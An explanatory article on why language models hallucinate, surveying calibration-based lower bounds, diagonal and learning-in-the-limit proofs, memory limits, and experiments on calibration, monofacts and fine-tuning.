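The theorem gives a prediction only once we know how often the classifier must fail. OpenAI's researchers work this out for arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. The source gives the right answer some of the time and otherwise replies "I don't know".

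If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, we can fix the model first and choose the birthday at random afterwards, as in the earlier proof. Suppose the model labels a fraction f of the 365 dates valid. The true date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the model mislabels it with probability 1 − f. It mislabels a randomly chosen wrong date with probability f. The test gives true and wrong dates equal weight, so the model's average error rate on unseen birthdays is ½ whatever f is, the same as a coin toss.

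The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which here means the probability that the source's next exchange answers a question that nobody answered in the training data. Doubling it, as the theorem does, gives the missing mass itself. The singleton rate provides an estimate: count the prompts that the training data answer exactly once, and divide by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

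error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the model is calibrated, so that δ is zero. The guaranteed minimum then depends on the size of the training set.

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling error | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
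| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

For birthdays, the allowance for lucky guesses falls from 82 percentage points in the original theorem to 2/K here, or about half a point. This is partly because the new proof uses the threshold to limit lucky guesses directly, and partly because it assumes that birthdays are independent. Over many independent birthdays, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the loose inequality that weakened the earlier bound is unnecessary.

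As before, there is a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the lower bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, there is a 99% probability that its error rate is at most 20.1%.

This model can output "I don't know", but only as often as the source does. An author who writes "I don't know her birthday" is reporting a gap in their own knowledge, and those gaps differ from the model's. More abstention in the training text does lower the bound, because the singleton rate counts only prompts that received an answer. But matching how often people admit ignorance is a poor substitute for abstaining on the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

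### What abstaining does to the bound

In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala raised an obvious objection to the claim that the error rate must be at least twice the misclassification rate. A model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error.

Suppose the source answers 90% of questions and abstains on the other 10%, while the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 on every question. The model then classifies all abstentions as valid and all answers as invalid. It mislabels 90% of the valid pairs and none of the invalid ones, so its misclassification rate is 45%, and twice that is 90%. All of the model's replies are above the threshold, compared with 10% of the source's. The difference, δ, is 90%, the share of questions the source answers. The bound is 90% − k/K − 90%, which is below zero, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

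A model can escape the bound without being this unhelpful. Here are four models, again for a source that answers every birthday question, with training data that cover 80% of the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | δ | Bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a random date when it hasn't seen the answer | 80.1% | 19.9% | 0% | 0 | 19.5% |
| Says July 3 when it hasn't seen the answer | 80.1% | 19.9% | 0% | 0.2 | none |
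| Abstains when it hasn't seen the answer | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.2 | none |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | none |

Most users would want the third model. It gives up almost no correct answers and makes no errors, but its δ equals the missing mass. The second model has nearly the same δ but is wrong as often as the first. A model must therefore be poorly calibrated to avoid these errors, but poor calibration alone is not enough, as Das and Srivastava's result also implies.

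The preprint concludes that "language models which do not err must not be calibrated". Here, calibration means δ, a form of generative calibration checked at a single threshold. The conclusion also assumes that the source answers questions the model cannot answer. Otherwise, the misclassification rate could be low, and there would be no conflict between calibration and avoiding errors. The *Nature* version's remark that post-trained models should be poorly calibrated also refers to δ, and the third model in the table could still have perfect confidence calibration.

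OpenAI's researchers describe a system that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't answer from these. In the talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said he saw no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero, but that current tests discourage this by scoring "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

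Zero errors is thus easy to achieve on its own. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the substantive issue is coverage, meaning how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever hallucinating. The theorem puts a lower limit on errors for calibrated models but has no term for usefulness, so it can't be used to distinguish the third model in the table from the fourth.

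### Errors with other causes

Rare facts are only one reason a classifier fails. The theorem applies to all the others too, which is the new proof's main advantage over the old one.

Some models can't represent the pattern they need. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of …" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, here "out of", so it must treat the two sentences identically. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. The example has two possible endings and doesn't allow abstention. OpenAI's researchers prove a separate bound for such cases. The bound has no δ in it, so a model that must choose an answer can't avoid these errors by giving up calibration.

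More recent models had similar trouble counting letters. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. Other companies' chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 7. The models received the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, then DeepSeek-V3's errors came from the model rather than its training data.

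Other questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. Suppose the source contains encrypted messages and their correct decryptions. Without the key, an efficient program can't tell a correct decryption from a random message much better than chance, so its misclassification rate is close to one half. A calibrated model must then give a wrong decryption nearly every time. Here, too, "I don't know" is a valid reply, and a model that gives it avoids these errors but has a higher δ.

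The theorem assumes error-free training text, but real text contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and base models repeat them. The researchers don't treat this case formally, but they note that post-training has reduced some of these errors. A model might also get a question like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because it is rare in the training text.

Limited memory is a more serious difficulty for the model that answers what it has seen and abstains on the rest, because it must distinguish the two. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this problem under generous conditions. The training data are perfect, and the model only has to tell a finite list of known facts from a vastly larger number of other plausible statements. It gives each statement a confidence score. The minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler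 divergence between the distribution of scores for facts and the distribution for all other statements, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

Suppose a model has five bits of memory for each fact. By this formula, if it recognizes every fact, it must also accept about 3% of the false statements. To cut that to 0.1% with the same memory, it would have to reject about 40% of the facts, so it would make fewer false commitments but more false abstentions.

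Guo and Li also find the strategy that minimizes cross-entropy on these true-or-false judgments for a model with limited memory. It assigns high confidence to every fact, and it assigns each false statement either no confidence or the same confidence as a fact. An instruction to abstain when confidence is low would therefore miss all the false statements that get the same confidence as facts. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models that they trained further on invented ID numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs). A model that can look facts up in an external database avoids the trade-off because it no longer has to store them all.

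## Do other proofs show that hallucination can never be removed?

Several proofs that don't assume calibration conclude that hallucination is inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean that a model must make at least one error, that it must make errors often, or that it can't avoid errors even by abstaining. The first claim is much weaker than the second, because a model that is wrong once in a trillion answers still makes errors, but few users would notice them.

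### A truth built to contradict every model

The broadest of these proofs comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and can't do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that gives an output for every input. It represents the truth as a function that assigns each input exactly one correct output, and it counts any other output as a hallucination. This definition covers mistakes in arithmetic and logic as well as false statements of fact.

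We can put all the models in one numbered list and all the questions in another. For simplicity, we'll assume every answer is a whole number. Here are the first three models and questions, with two ways to construct a truth.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 8 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **7** | 4 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 8 | **3** |
| Truth that guarantees one error per model | 5 | 8 | 4 |
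| Truth that guarantees endless errors | 5 | 9 | 5 |

If the correct answers are the numbers on the diagonal (in bold) plus 1, Model 1 is wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2, and so on, however long the list is. This is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Every model makes endless errors if the correct answer to question n is chosen to differ from the answers of Models 1 through n. On question 2, Models 1 and 2 answer 8 and 7, so the correct answer can be 9. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, Model 2 on every question from the second onward, and Model 3 on every question from the third onward at the latest.

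More training doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training as a separate entry. Combining several models doesn't help either, because the combination is also a program. But the construction requires a program that can produce the list, and one exists for models whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say this includes all current models. For computable models in general, they choose a different truth for each model.

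The argument is weak because Xu and colleagues start with the model and then choose a truth that contradicts it. For any truth they construct, some program can compute it and would answer every question correctly. Their theorem therefore rules out a model that is right in every conceivable world, but not one that is right in ours. They infer that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is "a part of the real world", but a truth designed to contradict a list of programs is not evidence that models must get birthdays or book titles wrong.

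Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are more than a quadrillion such strings for n = 50. No model with the running-time limit above can finish the task for every n. But they concede that their theory doesn't explain errors on problems that models can compute, and that they show little about probability. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from a database or search engine.

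### Infinitely many errors, almost never seen

An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The 21st model in the list above must be wrong on every question from the 21st onward, but users ask those questions less than one time in a million.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. The paper first strengthens the diagonal argument by constructing a single truth on which every program makes infinitely many errors. (No program can compute this truth, since a program that did would make no errors.) It then shows that even for such a truth, a training procedure can push the probability of an error below any chosen level, given enough correct examples.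 This holds however often people ask each question.

Their procedure memorizes every question and answer in the training data and gives an empty reply to any other question. It works because very long questions must be rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set will almost certainly contain nearly all the questions people ask with any frequency.

The amount of data that is "large enough" can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no procedure can succeed on every source with an amount of data fixed in advance. For any procedure and any number of examples, there is some truth and some distribution of questions for which the error rate averages at least one half. They don't think real models need so much data, because real language has structure that a model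 can use and that they left out of their proof.

This reply shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) infers frequent errors from infinitely many when it concludes from a diagonal argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But the reply is not evidence that real models make few errors. The memorizing procedure fails on questions missing from its training data, and the probability of those questions is called the missing mass. For a fixed source, the missing mass shrinks toward zero as the data grow, which is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound for any particular training set.

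### Saying something true without covering the whole truth

Another line of work is about what a model can learn from true examples alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks an infinite set of strings, called a language, from a list that the algorithm knows. The opponent then reveals the strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must produce a new string from the same set. It never finds out whether its strings were right. If we think of the set as all the true statements, a string outside it is a hallucination.

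*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the main results with a family of sets in which each "statement" is an integer. The true statements are either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward, such as −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on.

In this family, an algorithm can easily produce new true statements by adding 1 to the largest number so far. The result is in every set the opponent could have picked, so the algorithm never makes an error.

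But no algorithm can always work out which set the opponent picked. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from 0 upward". The opponent then shows −1 and resumes counting upward until the algorithm guesses "from −1 upward", then does the same with −2, and so on. If the algorithm never makes the expected guess at some stage, the opponent counts upward forever, and that guess would have been correct. If the algorithm always makes the expected guess, the opponent eventually shows every integer, so the true set is all the integers and the algorithm has been wrong infinitely often.

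E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identification is impossible for most interesting families. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is nevertheless possible for every family whose sets can be put in a numbered list. After some finite number of steps, their algorithm produces only true statements.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidate sets that contain all the examples so far, with each set lying inside the one before. It produces a new string from the last set it has reached in the chain. The true set eventually joins the chain, and every later set is a subset of it. However, the algorithm may draw on a smaller and smaller part of the true set. In the integer family, for example, adding 1 to the largest number will never produce −5.

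Charikar and Pabbaraju asked whether an algorithm can avoid this narrowing. They require that, from some point in the game onward, if the examples stopped and the algorithm continued alone forever, it would produce only finitely many more falsehoods. Its output after the examples stopped, together with the examples and its earlier statements, must also include every truth.

No algorithm can do this for the integer family. The opponent again counts up from 0. If the true set were "from 0 upward", stating infinitely many negative numbers would produce infinitely many falsehoods, so the algorithm must reach a point where its remaining output would contain only finitely many negative numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and counts upward until the remaining output would contain only finitely many numbers below −1, then moves on to −2, and so on. This eventually reveals every integer, so the true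 set is all the integers. But at each of these points, the algorithm would have left out infinitely many negative numbers. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that even an algorithm that chooses outputs at random can't guarantee success with a probability above one half.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a similar conflict when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. They require a model's possible outputs to become exactly the set of unseen truths as the training data grow. For most families of sets, a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot meet this requirement.

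Neither result shows how often errors occur. Kalavasis and colleagues count a model as hallucinating if it gives any probability above zero to a falsehood. In another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples, the true set is either all the integers or all the integers except one. An algorithm that recites 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers every truth and makes at most one false statement. It meets Charikar and Pabbaraju's standard, but not the stricter one of Kalavasis and colleagues.

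Most users also don't need every truth. In the family of starting points, a model that outputs only numbers at least as large as its smallest example never makes an error. If the examples are independent random draws, then after 999 examples the chance that the next one is smaller than all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000 on average, because each of the 1,000 draws is equally likely to be the smallest. The model misses some truths, but only ones the source rarely produces.

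Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the model also sees examples labeled false, it can cover all the truths without errors, in the limit, for any family that can be put in a numbered list. In the integer family, the model can treat every integer as true until it sees a false one, then treat the truths as starting at the smallest true example so far, and it will eventually be right. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could play the role of the examples labeled false.

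### Two models and too little evidence

The integer family is easy to learn from random examples because the algorithm can use the fact that every number above a true one is also true. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies learners without such information. Its main negative result doesn't assume calibration, and it applies even when all the training data are true and the learner has only two models to choose from.

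In their proof, statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. One model makes statements only from the left half, and the other only from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, but only scattered points in the right half are. The other world is the mirror image. In both worlds, about half the training examples come from each side.

A repeated example would show which world the learner is in, because it would almost certainly be one of the scattered points. But with 1,000 examples and well over two million scattered points, repeats are unlikely. Without them, the training data look the same in both worlds, and the learner has to guess. In at least one of the worlds, it picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and every output of that model is false.

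This result does give a high error rate, but it depends on a world chosen to make the learner fail and on a choice between two ready-made models. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner free to produce any model could just repeat its training examples and never hallucinate.

They also show how a learner can safely go further if it knows enough about the structure of the facts. This depends on the VC dimension of the family of possible truths, the largest number of statements that can be true or false in every combination. The integer family has a VC dimension of 1, because the larger of any two numbers can't be false if the smaller is true. When the VC dimension is finite, a learner can keep its error rate below any chosen level and still be as informative as its source, although the computation may be impractical. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension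 divided by the chosen error rate.

Birthdays have a much higher VC dimension. A million statements, each giving a possible birthday for a different person, could be true or false in any combination. The guarantee then requires millions of examples, which fits Kalai and Vempala's view that arbitrary facts are the difficult ones.

### Too little memory

A fact in the training data still takes up space in the model. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) separate errors on facts missing from the training data from errors on facts that were in the data but that the model stored imprecisely. They calculate the second kind of error with rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression.

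Recording one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits. If a model has only 4 bits of memory per person and must always give a date, its error rate is at least 42% by the standard formula. The model could instead use the same memory to store 47% of the birthdays exactly and abstain on the rest. It would then give fewer correct answers (47% instead of up to 58%) but no wrong ones, provided it could tell which birthdays it had stored.

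Guo and Li showed that this ability takes memory too. If a model accepts every known fact, each extra bit of memory per fact halves the share of falsehoods it also accepts. With 20 bits, the share is about one in a million. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, no finite amount of memory per fact brings the share to zero unless the model rejects every fact.

Even a model that accepts only one in a million plausible falsehoods can accept a large number in total, because there are so many of them. In one experiment, Guo and Li trained a model to recognize 10,000 invented ID numbers out of ten trillion possible ones. At 20 bits per ID, almost ten million false IDs would pass as real. The theorem therefore implies a large problem for a system that searches all possible IDs for one that looks familiar, but a small one for a system that checks a single random ID.

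A model can also have much less memory available for such facts than one would expect from its size. Guo and Li estimate that their small models, trained from scratch, stored about two bits per parameter. When they adapted a pretrained model by training a small set of added parameters, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. Relative to the theoretical minimum, real book numbers took at least as much memory to store as invented IDs.

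### Can abstention replace the errors?

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes the arguments from calibration, memory and coverage as complementary. The arguments also prove different things. The table includes Das and Srivastava's bound, which also doesn't require calibration.

| Proof | When must errors occur? | How often? | If the model may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | when the truth is chosen to contradict the model | possibly almost never | it can avoid all errors |
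| Charikar and Pabbaraju; Kalavasis and colleagues | when the model must cover every truth, for many families | no rate given | it can avoid errors but misses truths |
| Wu and colleagues | when the learner must pick one of two models in an unfavorable world | always, if it picks the wrong model | it can avoid all errors |
| Das and Srivastava | almost certainly, when the model makes unseen statements | nearly as often as it makes them | it can avoid all errors |
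| Guo and Li | when the model has limited memory and accepts some facts | halves with each extra bit per fact, if it accepts all facts | fewer errors, but more rejected facts |

None of these proofs shows that a model that is free to abstain must state falsehoods. The diagonal argument works only if the model gives an answer to contradict. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world, but not necessarily in the actual one.

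Whether the memorizing procedure of Suzuki and colleagues hallucinates depends on how we score its empty reply. They count that reply as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If we count it as abstention, the procedure never hallucinates, however little training data it has, and more data only lets it answer more questions.

The results on coverage and memory do limit what abstention can achieve. A model that withholds every doubtful statement will omit some true ones. The coverage theorems don't establish how many, and such omissions were rare in the integer example. Guo and Li quantify the tradeoff between accepting falsehoods and rejecting facts.

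## Do real models hallucinate as the theory predicts?

According to Kalai and Vempala's bound, a calibrated model's minimum hallucination rate rises with the number of facts that appear only once in its training data. Researchers can test this prediction, but it applies to real models only if pretraining makes them calibrated, which researchers can also test.

### Are base models calibrated?

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the four options. For the base model, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. Post-training made the match much worse, although the base and post-trained models did about equally well on multiple-choice exams.

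On a multiple-choice test, the two senses of calibration are nearly the same. The model's probability of answering "B" is also its confidence that B is correct, and a source that always answers correctly gives "B" with a probability of either 1 or 0. But the model can only choose from the listed options, so it can't invent an answer as models do on open questions. To test calibration on open questions, researchers have to compare meanings rather than words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

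Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 evaluations on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. They sampled 50 replies to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The base models that gave short answers were well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters, and neither size nor accuracy made much difference. This fits the theory, in which calibration comes from the training objective and not from knowing a lot. The base models that reasoned step by step were unexpectedly underconfident on grade-school mathematics problems, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead over the others.

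A model that has memorized its training examples may be overconfident about new ones, as image classifiers often are. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in overconfidence between classifiers and language models to when developers stop training them. Developers of classifiers often continue after the loss on fresh data has started to rise, as long as the number of errors keeps falling. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

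These results support the premise but don't fully establish it. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the model's probability of generating an answer, so their measure is closely related to generative calibration. However, they checked only the most common answer to each question, and the falsehoods in Kalai and Vempala's theorem can be spread across many unlikely answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect calibration to fail on questions unlike the training text, such as those in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

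### What post-training changes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the GPT-4 comparison with six open models. It tests each post-trained model both with plain text and in its usual chat format, which separates the user's words from the assistant's. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, in percentage points.

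| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10 | 22 | 25 |

On average, the gap grew from 6 points to 22, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Post-training itself accounted for most of the gap's growth, and the chat format added a little. The post-trained models also gave an answer a higher confidence score when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

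Only some post-training has this effect. Suppose a calibrated model answers a certain kind of question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A reward for correct answers favors the first answer, so with enough training the model's probability for it rises to 100%, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Training on examples of good replies doesn't push the model this way, because it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

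Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained on examples, and one trained both on examples and with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies. The first two were better calibrated than the third. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B. Training on examples cut the model's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while preference optimization and a form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable.

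Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy a model's information about its uncertainty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model trained by reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. A temperature of 2.5 flattens the probabilities, turning 97% and 3% into about 80% and 20%. The researchers cautioned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single temperature adjustment can't undo.

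In these tests, post-training mostly moved probability to the model's most likely answer rather than to "I don't know". The post-trained models are therefore closer to the model that outputs July 3 for any birthday missing from its training data than to the one that abstains, so their loss of calibration doesn't mean that they hallucinate less.

### Film facts and bigram models

Miao and Kearns tested the prediction itself in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. To measure miscalibration as Kalai and Vempala define it, they had to know the source exactly, so they built one from IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They copied each record a random number of times, following a Pareto distribution, so that a few records were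 very common and most were rare. They then drew 10,000 records at random from the enlarged collection. By changing the shape of the Pareto distribution, they could vary the monofact rate from about 0 to 100%.

Miao and Kearns then trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it. Such a model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give one thriller the year of another. Each model generated 10,000 records, and any record not among the true ones counted as a hallucination.

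The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%, as the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%. The 50% may look too low, because under the bound a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 100% should hallucinate at least 93% of the time, provided that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The other 7 points are the bound's allowance for sampling error with 10,000 training records.

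The bigram models were not perfectly calibrated, though, and their miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. When every training record is unique, almost every further record from the source will be new, so almost every record a calibrated model writes would be new too. The bigram models wrote true records about half the time. Most of these were presumably copies of training records, since joining parts of different records seldom produces a new true record. A model that copies training records more often than the source repeats them is miscalibrated, and the bound allows it to hallucinate less. For a hallucination rate of 50% to satisfy the bound, the miscalibration must be at least 43 points.

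| At a monofact rate of 100% | Points |
|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 100 |
| Allowance for sampling error | −7 |
| Observed hallucination rate | −50 |
| **Least miscalibration consistent with the bound** | **43** |

The slope of one half is not a general law. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects. (They describe calibration in words as a match between a statement's probability and its chance of being factual, which is confidence calibration. The quantity they calculate is Kalai and Vempala's generative one.)

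Because miscalibration and the monofact rate rose together, this experiment can't separate their effects. Miao and Kearns therefore held the monofact rate fixed and changed the models' calibration after training. A bigram model stores counts of how often one entry follows another. They chose some of a model's 5,000 training records and added one to the count of every pair of neighboring entries in them. Doing this for 312 records, about 6%, increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was largest at high monofact rates. Doing it for all 5,000 records changed nothing, because every count doubled and the proportions stayed the same.

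Developers of real models don't know the source, so they can't calculate miscalibration this way. Miao and Kearns instead group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output. Their version of the bound subtracts √(D/2) in place of the miscalibration, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. It also subtracts a further allowance for sampling error. In their experiments, D rose and fell with true miscalibration.

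But this comparison needs fresh text from the source, not the training data. A model that only copies its training data, in the same proportions, has a D of zero when compared with that data. For a large training set, the modified bound would then require a hallucination rate close to the monofact rate, even though the model never states a falsehood.

### Repeating some biographies

Miao and Kearns next tried transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They generated 10,000 fictitious biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They drew names from a pool of 100,000 but majors from only 174, so majors recurred far more often than names. They used four sets of templates to vary the wording. They sampled the biographies from Pareto distributions to produce training sets with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

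They fine-tuned two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured two kinds of error. The hallucination rate was the share of a model's freely written statements that were false. Inaccuracy was the share of wrong answers when they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is", and took its most likely completion. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. With ordinary training, the models hallucinated less, learned faster and recalled facts more accurately when the monofact rate was low.

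Miao and Kearns deliberately made a model miscalibrated by repeating some of its training examples. The repetition gives the model no new facts, so it doesn't reduce the missing mass. In one run with T5-Small, where the monofact rate was 27.65%, they waited until two-thirds of the way through training, then began showing the model a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies ten times as often as the rest. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high.

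The timing mattered, and it mattered in opposite ways for the two kinds of model.

| Model | Late repetition | Early repetition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Small and Large) | fewer hallucinations | little or no change | little or no change |
| GPT-2 (Medium and Large) | more hallucinations | 8–10% reduction | little or no change |

The bound is compatible with all of these results, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual rate. Most current chatbots are built like GPT-2, which lacks T5's separate parts for reading input and writing output, so GPT-2's 8–10% reduction is a better guide to them than T5's 40%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated examples differently, but they did not test this explanation.

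Miao and Kearns think repetition reduces hallucination by concentrating a model's output on statements it has learned well, so that it produces fewer of the uncertain ones, where truths and falsehoods look alike. This fits Das and Srivastava's theorem that a model producing fewer unseen statements has a lower minimum hallucination rate, whatever its calibration.

In T5-Small, prompted recall stopped improving once late repetition began, though it did not get worse. Without the repetition, recall continued to improve slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed higher. Repetition also takes more computation. Miao and Kearns report that it reduced hallucination by up to 38% with one and a half times the ordinary computation, and by up to 62% with two and a half times.

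The model may also favor the repeated facts. If 500 of 10,000 biographies each appear ten times, they make up about a third of the training text, and the model may write about those 500 people far too often. That would make it less useful to someone asking about anyone else. Miao and Kearns compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified one of its internal features. Another risk is that models trained on too many copies tend to memorize examples instead of learning rules, such as how to add, which is why developers remove duplicates. Miao and Kearns didn't test whether repetition harms that kind of learning.

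### Chemical formulas

The models in these experiments were small and old, but Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two recent open models, gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on data with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. A monofact here is a set of chemical elements that appears in only one training example.

In gpt-oss-20b, the effect of the monofact rate on hallucination depended on which materials the questions covered. For materials in the training data, a higher monofact rate led the model to produce more formulas that were not in that data, all of them wrong, as the theory predicts. For other materials from the same 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, which also agrees with the prediction.

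For materials that first appeared in the 2025 database, hallucinations fell as the monofact rate rose. At every monofact rate, between 98% and 99% of the formulas the model proposed for these materials were new to it, so that share could hardly grow. Training on more one-off combinations of elements made a larger share of the new formulas correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between the two databases. About 72% of the 2025 materials combined elements in ways that the training data didn't contain. The monofact rate estimates how much is missing from a sample of a particular source, and that estimate need not apply to questions from another source.

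Even within the 2024 database, the experiment tests only the direction of the effect, because the Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample and Uzunoglu and colleagues selected examples to reach each monofact rate. A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, so they also tested whether this diversity could explain the increase in discoveries. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate when they fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in a set of 10,000 examples.

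After three or five passes through the same training data, calibration error now rose with the monofact rate, and discoveries no longer did. This resembles the bigram experiments, where growing miscalibration also weakened the effect of monofacts. However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Uzunoglu and colleagues measured confidence calibration, using how often the same formula recurred in 16 attempts.

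### New facts can damage old ones

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know, but the model can then start to get other facts wrong. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using questions based on Wikipedia, such as "What is the capital of France?" They first asked the model each question in several ways. They classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

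In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these old facts reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, as the model learned the format of the questions. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the drop.

| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
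|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none included | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| The same, changing only feed-forward layers | 94% | 78% |
| The same, changing only attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| The same, with self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

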